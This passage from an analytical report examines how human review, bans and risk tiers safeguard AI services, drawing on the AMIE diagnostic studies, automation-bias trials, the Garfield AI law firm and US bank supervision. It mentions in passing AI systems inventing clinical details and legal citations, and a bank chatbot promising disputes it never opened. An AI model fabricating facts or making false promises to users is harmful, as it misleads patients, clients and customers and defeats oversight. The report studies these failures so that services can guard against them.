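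Any small-model service could easily copy that closing question. The wait for an email is dangerous, though, because a patient who may be bleeding shouldn't have to wait for a physician to reach her case. A service with this design should let the AI tell such patients to seek emergency care and move their cases to the front of the queue.

### Better notes, but not better after editing

Actors presented 60 invented cases to AMIE, to 20 early-career primary care physicians, and to a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups of clinicians worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. More experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews, and independent physicians then rated the results.

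| | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct (graded by a language model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages the reviewer sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

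Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. None of the clinicians had trained for this way of working, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. The cases were also text-only, with actors instead of patients.

Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 60% as long as a full text consultation had in an earlier study. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians', which slowed the reviewers down. Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that physicians found the work mentally demanding.

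Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. In 43.3% of cases, the raters thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message to the patient appropriately. But the reviewers were good at correcting details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations.

The study's design may partly explain these results. AMIE's diagnoses started with high ratings, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Reviewers and raters may also have wanted different things from a note, and the reviewers had no training for the task. Still, these physicians had the full transcript and the authority to rewrite the advice, and they knew to act as if they were responsible for the patient. If review often fails to improve a diagnosis under those conditions, an operator shouldn't assume that it will work in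 a busier clinic.

The reviewers also had less authority than it appears. In interviews, they asked for ways to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care. A reviewer who suspects a blood clot needs to be able to ask the patient about breathlessness, and rewording a message is a poor substitute for asking.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. This version of AMIE discussed possible diagnoses with patients, so the study didn't test Google's delayed-review design.

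The supervising physicians stopped none of the chats. They spoke up about three: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. By the rule of three, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

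AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. AMIE's certainty rose about as much during a conversation when its final list was wrong as when it was right, so a rise in certainty wouldn't help an operator choose which cases to review.

Halfway through the study, after 50 patients, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the research servers had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss in performance. The 90% figure combines both models, and with about 50 patients each, even a fairly large difference between them would be hard to detect.

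Physicians had access to AMIE's summary and transcript before they saw the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read them. Staff had to email the documents by hand, a problem that better software could fix. In this study the physician examined the patient anyway, but in a service where review is the only safeguard, an unread transcript would mean nobody had checked the advice.

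Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole chat, so it suits an early trial better than a service meant to save money. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the chat. Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care, which could provide much better evidence than a study of 100 patients at one clinic.

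### Deliberately wrong advice

The second experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

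Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded the answers.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
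|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. If the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT did as well as the first group, those who did consult it were right in only about half of the cases with planted errors. This is a rough calculation from published averages, but it suggests that many trained physicians will follow a wrong recommendation.

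The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT with planted errors was worse than no help. It also doesn't show how physicians behave when errors are rare. A physician who sees three bad recommendations out of six might become suspicious, but could become careless after months of good ones.

An older experiment gives some reason to worry that physicians will review AI output carelessly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

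### Newer trials and a contrary result

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested warnings meant to reduce this problem. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, whose color was based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

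That gain is useful for an addition that takes few resources, though the confidence interval includes very small gains. The traffic light also doesn't flag mistakes that all three models make.

Another study found physicians much harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a persuasive explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, but primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students were more easily misled than experienced physicians.

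Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. This may partly explain why the studies disagree, but the experiments also differed in the physicians' experience, the kind of case and the errors, so it's hard to isolate one cause. For high-risk cases, an operator could show the reviewer the patient's transcript first, ask for a one-line diagnosis, and then show the model's draft. Google's review screen conveniently puts the transcript and draft side by side, but this makes it easy to read the answer first.

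Reviewers also need something to check the answer against. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Speech-recognition notes are easier to verify if the reviewer knows what the speaker meant to say or can replay the recording. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to notice.

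The results were much worse for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which are closer to what a small-model service would produce. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study in which physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the drafts with errors.

### The error rate after review

Suppose a small model is wrong in 5% of the cases that physicians review, and the physicians catch and correct 60% of its errors. The other 40% get through, so 2% of patients still receive a wrong answer. (Both inputs are illustrative.)

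Physicians can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let e be the model's error rate, r the share of errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of right answers that they spoil. The error rate after review is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)w.

If reviewers change 1% of right answers to wrong ones, the error rate in the example is 2% + 0.95% = 2.95%. The table shows other combinations, all for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. The correction rates in the first and last rows come from the speech-recognition notes and the patient messages, on the assumption that reviewers correct every error they notice.

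| Errors corrected | No right answers spoiled | 1% spoiled | 3% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.60% | 1.55% | 3.45% |
| 60% | 2.00% | 2.95% | 4.85% |
| One-third | 3.33% | 4.28% | 6.18% |

If physicians correct 60% of errors, review stops reducing the number of errors once the share of right answers they make wrong (w) reaches about 3.2%. The AMIE study doesn't give a value for w, because its raters judged the quality of diagnoses instead of marking each edit right or wrong. But edits lowered the quality in 21.7% of cases. If even one in seven of those edits had turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one, w would be about 3%.

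Review also becomes less useful as the model improves. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewers would correct 0.6 errors per 100 answers and introduce 0.99, slightly increasing the total. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it introduces do less harm than those it corrects, as an unnecessary blood test does less harm than a missed clot.

These figures also raise the error cost at which a $20 review breaks even, which was $500 when the reviewer was right 99% of the time. If reviewers correct 60% of errors and make 1% of right answers wrong, they reduce errors by only about two per 100 answers, and review pays for itself only when an error costs at least $976.

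### Staff hours for 10,000 conversations a day

The cost of review depends mainly on how many conversations physicians read and how long each one takes. The following estimate uses these illustrative inputs:

- A full text consultation takes a physician 20 minutes, so a review takes 12 (the 60% from the AMIE study).
- A review costs $20, which corresponds to $100 an hour.
- The small model is wrong in 5% of conversations. It escalates 20% of them, and these contain half of its errors.
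- Physicians correct 60% of the errors they review and spoil 1% of the right answers.
- Sampled review happens after the patient has received the answer.

| Policy | Reviews a day | Staff hours | Cost | Patients initially given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sample | 500 | 100 | $10,000 | 500 |
| Escalated cases only | 2,000 | 400 | $40,000 | 368 |
| Escalated cases and a 5% sample of the rest | 2,400 | 480 | $48,000 | 368 |
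| Every case | 10,000 | 2,000 | $200,000 | 295 |

If each physician can review for six hours a day, checking every case takes about 333 physicians, and checking only escalated cases takes 67. Without the AI, physicians would spend 3,333 hours on 10,000 consultations, so having them review every case saves at most 40% of their time, regardless of the model's price.

Reviewing the escalated cases prevents about 132 wrong answers a day, at roughly $300 each. Reviewing the rest as well prevents about 73 more, at about $2,200 each. Full review is therefore hard to justify if those 73 are minor errors, but cheap if many would be missed cancers or dangerous doses. These figures depend heavily on how well the escalation score identifies errors. If the model escalated at random, the 20% of cases it sent to physicians would contain only a fifth of its errors, and each prevented error would cost $976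 whether physicians reviewed only those cases or all of them.

Review time is uncertain too. In simulations, *For the record* found that editing an AI-drafted clinical note took an average of 4.5 minutes. At that rate, full review would drop to 750 hours a day, but a physician reading an unfamiliar conversation will probably need longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

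Reviewers' mistakes also distort the error rate that an operator estimates from a sample. If 5% of answers were wrong, a daily sample of 500 would contain about 25 wrong answers. Physicians would find 15 of them and object to about five correct answers, so the operator would record an error rate of 4%. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors, the recorded rate would be about 2.6%.

To correct for this, an operator can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue, as the automation-bias trial did. The planted cases have to be invented or old, so that no patient receives the advice. With about 90 planted cases, the operator could measure a 60% catch rate to within ten percentage points. Reviewing them at 12 minutes each would take 18 hours of physicians' time, less than 1% of what full review takes in a single day.

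## Garfield AI: a law firm authorised to run on a language model

Garfield AI, an English law firm, relies partly on a system that can't produce the riskiest kinds of answer, which leaves reviewers less to catch. The firm helps clients recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, using language models to draft the documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed the firm on March 14, 2025, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. Garfield was the first purely AI-based firm the SRA had authorised.

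Garfield may use a small model, but its founder told the Law Gazette only that the model was "enterprise grade". Other legal AI companies disclose more. Harvey (2025), for example, lists the models behind its legal assistant, including OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini and nano. By default, the assistant chooses among the listed models automatically. Garfield's safeguards would suit a small model because they don't depend on the model detecting its own errors.

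### From invoice to court papers

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, after years of helping his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who hadn't paid. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* and Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, an episode of the firm's own podcast, describe how a claim proceeds:

| Stage | What the software does | Who approves |
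|---|---|---|
| Client uploads the invoice and any contract | Extracts the facts and checks that the claim qualifies | Client confirms or corrects the facts |
| Polite reminder (£2) or formal letter before action (£7.50) | Drafts the letter, which discloses that Garfield is an AI | Client and solicitor |
| Debtor replies | Assesses the debtor's reasons and drafts a response | Client and solicitor |
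| Claim goes to court | Drafts the claim form and particulars, then files them electronically | Client and solicitor |
| Debtor ignores or admits the claim | Applies for judgment, or deals with a request for more time | Client and solicitor |
| Debtor defends the claim | Drafts the response, trial bundle and written argument | Client and solicitor |
| Hearing | Nothing | Client or a barrister argues the case |

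The language models work inside a conventional program that limits what they can do at each stage. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an interview with both founders, Long explains that ordinary code checks the £10,000 limit and the limitation period. A creditor normally has six years to sue, or 12 if the contract is a deed. Long's team spent most of its time on testing. In one test, Garfield plays a user who may or may not have a valid claim.

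The code can still go wrong if a language model gives it the wrong date. Suppose a British invoice was due on 10/12/2020, meaning December 10. The client has until about December 10, 2026 to sue. If the model reads the date the American way, as October 12, the code will reject a valid claim made in the last weeks before the deadline. Garfield shows clients the details it has extracted so they can correct such mistakes, but a client who doesn't know why the date matters may not look closely. A refusal produces no letter for a solicitor to check, so a firm like this should review a sample of its refusals as well as its documents.

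### What the regulator required

The application took eight months. In its announcement, the SRA set out the protections it had looked for:

- The software takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases.
- The firm has processes to check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest.
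- It supervises claims more closely in the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.
- The firm carries at least the minimum insurance that the SRA demands of every law firm.

The Law Gazette reports that the SRA's conditions for approving Garfield included client approval and the bar on case law, but the official register lists only general licence terms, so an outsider can't tell whether Garfield would need permission to drop the bar. The firm does meet the SRA every quarter. The two had agreed on a quiet six-month launch, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reports that Garfield had to launch publicly after journalists noticed it.

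Client approval is a good way to catch factual errors, since a plumber knows which boiler he fitted and what he charged. But most clients won't notice a legal mistake, such as leaving out something a judge needs, so a solicitor also has to read the particulars of claim.

Accountability and insurance give the firm a reason to pay for that reading. If Garfield negligently loses a client's £7,000 claim, the client can seek £7,000 from the firm or its insurer. Doctronic had much less to lose under its original terms of service. Money is also a fairly complete remedy for a lost debt, though not for a lost home.

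### Why a ban can replace a threshold

A confidence threshold may do little to stop false citations, because a model can score an invented case as highly as a real one. Suppose a model offers 1,000 citations, of which 50 are false, and 40 of the false ones score above the threshold. Those 40 would get through, whereas a ban on citations would block all 50 even if the scores were useless.

The ban also removes the 950 genuine citations. Garfield can work without them because small debt claims mostly depend on facts, such as whether the client did the work and whether the customer paid. A service that advised on employment discrimination could hardly function without case law. Banning a type of answer is therefore a good safeguard when the model often gets it wrong and users rarely need it.

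A ban on case law doesn't prevent omissions, though. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* describes a television documentary in which Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared court papers for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who wasn't told who had written which, preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but thought a judge would have to ask quite a few questions. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one case and one assessor, who may have recognised her trainee's style.

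Garfield seems to keep to its task fairly well. Young says the software turns away clients who try to bring other kinds of claim. When the Law Gazette put its standard interview questions to it, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not give legal advice, and then that it didn't know. The line between process and advice is less clear. Legal Era reports that Garfield's website disclaimed advice on the merits of a case, yet the software assesses defences and drafts replies to them, which is hard to do without some view of the merits.

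The firm also plans to widen its scope, and has talked of adding claims over rent arrears, loans and housing in disrepair. A disrepair claim can depend on what the landlord knew, how bad the damp was and what counts as a reasonable repair, so the facts vary far more than they do with unpaid invoices. Garfield's record on invoices would be weak evidence of how well it handles such claims, much as Doctronic's record on antihistamines is weak evidence of how well it handles blood thinners. Young himself thinks current language models can't handle claims worth hundreds of thousands of pounds.

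### Open legal questions and false citations

A general chatbot has no such boundary. A tenant can ask it whether to withhold rent, and the answer may depend on the lease, the country, a recent judgment and a letter the tenant hasn't mentioned. The chatbot can also cite legal authorities to support any answer it gives.

Lawyers, as well as people without them, still submit false citations to the courts. In *Al-Haroun*, which the High Court in London decided in June 2025, the claimant's side relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools and his solicitor hadn't checked it; presumably each trusted the other. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, describes two more examples from 2026. Pinsent Masons, another large firm, misled the High Court on the basis of AI search results and reported itself to the SRA. In *Munir*, an immigration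 tribunal dealt with incorrect citations in two cases and warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to be referred to the regulator. In September, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reported on a lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations to defend himself before a disciplinary tribunal.

These cases show that experienced firms have let false material through. They include only errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how often AI invents a citation or whether small models do it more than large ones.

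An operator could catch most invented cases by having ordinary software look up each citation in a database. But Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* points out that a genuine case may not support the argument built on it. In its example, a system finds the right judgment on exclusivity rebates but wrongly presents the judgment's economic test as compulsory in every later case. A database lookup would not catch this error. Someone has to read the judgment, and also know whether the answer has missed a more important one.

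American lawyers have a duty to do this reading. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts needn't reread them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. Court filings are stricter. Before submitting anything, the lawyer has to review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct the errors. (The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules.)

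The opinion doesn't apply in England, but its distinction would suit Garfield. The firm could check only a sample of its reminder letters once it has good evidence that they are accurate, while a solicitor continues to read every document that goes to court.

### How much checking the fees can pay for

At launch, Young checked everything himself. He told The Geek in Review (2025), a legal technology podcast, that this wasn't realistic in the longer term and that he planned to move to sampling, with most of his attention on defended claims. In autumn 2025 Young, a solicitor, was still checking each document before it went out. He said he would hire more solicitors if he couldn't keep up, and add automated checks. *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) describes him as still reviewing AI-generated content and handling escalations in July 2026, but doesn't specify whether he read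 all the content.

The prices explain why he wants to sample. The trainee in the documentary charged £225 an hour before tax, or £3.75 a minute. At that rate, the £7.50 fee for a letter before action pays for two minutes of a solicitor's time, and the £2 fee for a reminder pays for 32 seconds. Reading an invoice, a contract and a letter in two minutes is barely possible. The £100 fee for court papers pays for almost 27 minutes, which is enough for a proper check. (A solicitor costs the firm less than clients pay, but the firm also has other expenses.)

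Young estimates that 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or another resolution without a court claim. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that clients had started more than 600 claims by June 2026, a little over a year after launch. That is about ten a week, of which perhaps two or three went to court. If the business grew tenfold, a solicitor spending 27 minutes on each set of initial court papers could check them all in about two working days a week. Garfield can therefore grow a great deal before cost could justify checking only a sample of court papers.

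English rules on supervising people now allow something similar. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Mazur* that unqualified staff may carry out litigation tasks if an authorised lawyer keeps responsibility and supervises them properly, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. The SRA's June 2026 guidance lets the lawyer direct routine work through a set process, with escalation for anything unusual, according to Solicitor News' *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling*. Under the guidance, firms should also record how they supervise each area of work and why. Young has argued that Garfield's software isn't a "person" under the relevant law, so the *Mazur* rules may not apply to it directly. They would still be a sensible minimum.

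Garfield's results so far don't show that sampling would be safe. It has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim started. But Young says many other law firms also find that most letters before action work, so much of the success may come from sending a solicitor's letter, whoever wrote it. A debtor might also pay even if the letter asks for too much interest. A regulator would most need to know how often Young has to correct a document, but the firm doesn't appear to have published that figure.

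There is especially little evidence on defended claims. Young says these make up 2% to 5% of cases, which would be 12 to 30 of the 600. Even if 30 defended claims had no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. In one defended claim, the freelance consultant Tamires Camal Taquidir won £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim at Wandsworth County Court on May 14, 2026. Garfield had prepared the papers, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. The dispute depended on an oral agreement, so the barrister's advocacy may have mattered a lot.

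### When some help is better than none

Taquidir couldn't afford lawyers. She spent about £400 on the case, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*. In English small claims, winners generally can't recover their legal fees from the loser, so hiring a solicitor to recover a small debt often isn't worth the cost. Young cites surveys that put uncollected small debts in England at between £6 billion and more than £23 billion a year. If a safeguard doubled Garfield's price, some of its clients would go back to writing off what they were owed.

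In the documentary, the trainee cost £960 more than Garfield. Under the acceptance rule, that extra cost is worth paying on a £2,000 debt only if the trainee raises the chance of winning by at least 48 percentage points. The threshold falls to 21 points on the builder's £4,500 debt and just under ten on a £10,000 debt. Even a mediocre service is an improvement for someone who would otherwise write off the debt.

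In 2026, though, the alternative to a regulated service is often a general chatbot, which can also work. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy supplier SSE over a defunct electricity meter. Successes like his are more likely to make the news than failed claims, but the AI clearly gave him more help than he would have had alone.

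The access argument fails when bad help leaves people worse off than no help. A person who receives a county court claim normally has 14 days to respond, or 28 if they first acknowledge it, and the deadline is on the court papers. Someone who trusts a chatbot's answer that they have "about a month" and does nothing may lose by default, when reading the form would have protected them. Suing can also leave people worse off. If Taquidir had lost on the counterclaim, she could have owed her client money, whereas if she had written off her fees, she would have lost only the fees.

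Widening access to legal help also doesn't justify skipping a solicitor's check that takes two minutes and costs £7.50. For a £7,000 claim close to its limitation date, checking the date is worthwhile if there is more than about a one in 930 chance that it will save the claim. Few clients would abandon a claim of that size over an extra £7.50. A service can keep its reminders at £2 and still send every claim with an approaching deadline to a solicitor, whatever the model's confidence.

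According to Young, the SRA wanted Garfield to perform at least as well as a reasonably competent human. It doesn't seem to have accepted a lower standard, such as being better than nothing, for the sake of access.

The debtor's interests count as well. The New Law Journal notes that Garfield acts only for claimants, so the people who receive its letters never chose to rely on it. Young argues that they benefit from clearly presented claims, and many probably do. But someone who doesn't owe the money, and can't afford a lawyer either, may pay because a law firm's letter frightens them. The client's lack of money doesn't justify making the debtor bear the risk of an unchecked claim. If Garfield starts checking only a sample of its letters, a solicitor should still read every letter to an individual who disputes the debt.

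## US bank supervision: matching checks to a model's importance

The SRA could look closely at Garfield because the firm does one job. A large bank may run hundreds of statistical models, for tasks from detecting fraud to predicting which borrowers will default, and can't check them all equally thoroughly. Since 2011, US bank supervisors have asked banks to check a model more thoroughly when more depends on it. They had conventional models in mind, but a bank whose chatbot uses a small language model in place of a large one can use the same approach to decide which answers need a strict threshold, a monitor or a person.

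### What supervisors ask banks to do

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the new version keeps the core of the old one.

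The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a bank manages the risks of a model, such as one that predicts which credit-card customers will stop paying. The bank lists the model in an inventory, with enough detail for others to understand its risks. People with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed validate the model, normally before first use. The bank then monitors whether the model still works as customers and markets change, and compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of customers would default but 4% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

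How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how much of the bank's business relies on its output. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

### Generative models fall outside the main guidance

The 2026 guidance doesn't cover chatbots that run on generative models. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The guidance also gives banks some leeway with the models it does cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and says supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

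Some parts of a chatbot service may still fall within the guidance. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade used a regression to turn a raw score into an estimated chance that an answer was right. That regression produces a number by statistical means and generates no text, so it seems to meet the agencies' definition of a model. At a large bank, the guidance could therefore apply to the component that scores the answers but not to the language model that writes them.

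The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, which covers uses including generative AI in customer service. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It creates no new requirements for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, but it shows what examiners may look for. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors for classifying a use of AI, including the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, and the effect on customers. A bank can then have a person approve each output before use, or have someone with the authority and practical ability to step in watch the system live. Monitoring can cover rare, harmful events as well as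 average performance.

The OCC suggests classifying systems by what they could do wrong rather than by how sophisticated they are. In its example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a bank can't relax its checks on an assistant because its model is small and cheap.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

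As of early December 2026, SR 11-7 is no longer in force, its replacement excludes generative models, and the OCC's framework for those models doesn't bind banks. Consumer law applies regardless of which model answers. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, but they don't appear to have done so yet.

### Disputes that a chatbot misses

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in June 2023 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, examined what happens when customers take problems to a bank's chatbot. An estimated 37% of Americans used one in 2022, and the ten largest commercial banks all had one. Chatbots saved about 70 cents per conversation compared with human agents.

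The CFPB worried that a chatbot might recognize a dispute only if the customer used particular words. Its announcement of the report also warned that a chatbot might fail to detect that a customer was invoking a federal right. Customers rarely cite the law. "I never made this payment" can be enough to start a debit-card dispute. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally refunds the money. If the chatbot answers with a list of recent transactions, nobody starts the investigation.

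To file a credit card dispute, the customer generally has to send written notice within 60 days of the statement, and a chat message may not count unless the bank accepts notices that way. An assistant that replies "thanks, I've noted your concern" could leave the customer thinking they have filed a dispute when they haven't.

One customer in the report was told twice through a bank's chat service that a dispute would be opened, but no dispute appeared either time. It isn't clear whether a program or a person made the promises, and the bureau had the same concern about employees who follow a rigid script. Another customer tried to pay a credit-card bill on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant kept leading them back to where they started, and they expected a late fee.

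Complaints like these don't measure how often chatbots fail. The report also dates from a time when much of the industry used simple chatbots based on menus or keywords. A current small language model should understand many more ways of saying "that wasn't me", but it can also write a fluent promise to open a dispute without opening one.

The report was still on the CFPB's website in July 2026, and the bureau doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. Withdrawing it would change little, because the CFPB said at the time that the report imposed no obligations and didn't interpret any law, and banks' duty to handle disputes comes from statutes and regulations.

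### Moving a bank's assistant to a small model

Suppose a bank's assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, and the bank replaces its large model with a small one. At the Fable and Haiku prices given earlier, the bank saves just under $2,000 a month. If 2,000 of the questions are card disputes worth an average of $400 each, five extra missed disputes a month would lose customers more than the bank saves. If the small model misses one more dispute in every hundred than the large one did, 20 more customers a month lose a total of $8,000.

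The bank keeps the $2,000 and its customers lose the $8,000, so the change may look like a success in the bank's accounts. The CFPB suspected that some companies automate partly for this kind of reason, since a machine may be less likely to waive a fee.

The bank can start by sorting questions by what a bad answer would cost, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how long they would have:

| Question | Likely loss | Reversible? | Deadline |
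|---|---|---|---|
| "What's my balance?" | A few dollars, or an overdraft fee | Usually | None |
| "I didn't make this payment" | The disputed amount, say $400 | Yes, if someone notices in time | Usually 60 days from the statement, but much sooner for a stolen debit card |
| "I can't pay this month" | Late fees and a damaged credit record, or sometimes a home | Partly | The next payment date, with legal deadlines before a foreclosure sale |
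| "Should I cash out my retirement account?" | Thousands of dollars in tax and lost growth | Sometimes | Generally 60 days to put the money back |

Under federal rules, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and it can disappear if the customer doesn't report unauthorized payments within 60 days of the statement. A chatbot that misses the first report can therefore cost the customer another $450 within days. Card networks often promise better protection.

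The bank can then assign safeguards to each kind of question:

| Question | Threshold | Monitor | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | The figure must match the account record exactly | Software logs every mismatch | If the customer asks for one |
| Card dispute | The small model answers alone only if it is at least 98% sure that the customer isn't disputing anything | Software checks that every promised dispute has a case number | An employee takes over the same day |
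| Hardship | As for disputes, but at least 99.2% sure | The bank looks for missed payments soon after a chat | A trained employee agrees a plan before the payment date |
| Investment | The small model may explain terms but never recommend anything | A second model looks for recommendations, and staff read a sample | A licensed adviser answers |

The 98% comes from applying the acceptance rule to a cost of $8 in employee time per conversation and $400 per missed dispute (1 − 8/400). For hardship requests, an assumed average loss of $1,000 gives 99.2%. These figures are illustrative, and a bank would need to use its own.

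Some small models give confidence scores that are too crude for such thresholds, as Gemini Flash Lite did in the Khan Academy study. The bank could instead have the large model read every message and reply with one word, such as "dispute", "hardship" or "neither". At Fable's prices that would cost about $800 a month, leaving almost $1,200 of the saving.

A question about an account balance needs no confidence score because ordinary software can look up the number, and the model only has to put it in a sentence. It also makes no sense to pay an employee $8 to check an answer that could cost the customer a few dollars. But "Why is my balance $400 lower than it should be?" may be a dispute, even though it looks like a balance question. The bank therefore has to sort every message, including later ones in a conversation that began with a harmless question.

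For investment questions, a ban works better than a confidence threshold, much as it does for Garfield's case law. A good answer depends on the customer's age, debts and other savings, which the chat may never mention, so the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is good. US securities rules also require a broker who recommends an investment to act in the customer's best interest.

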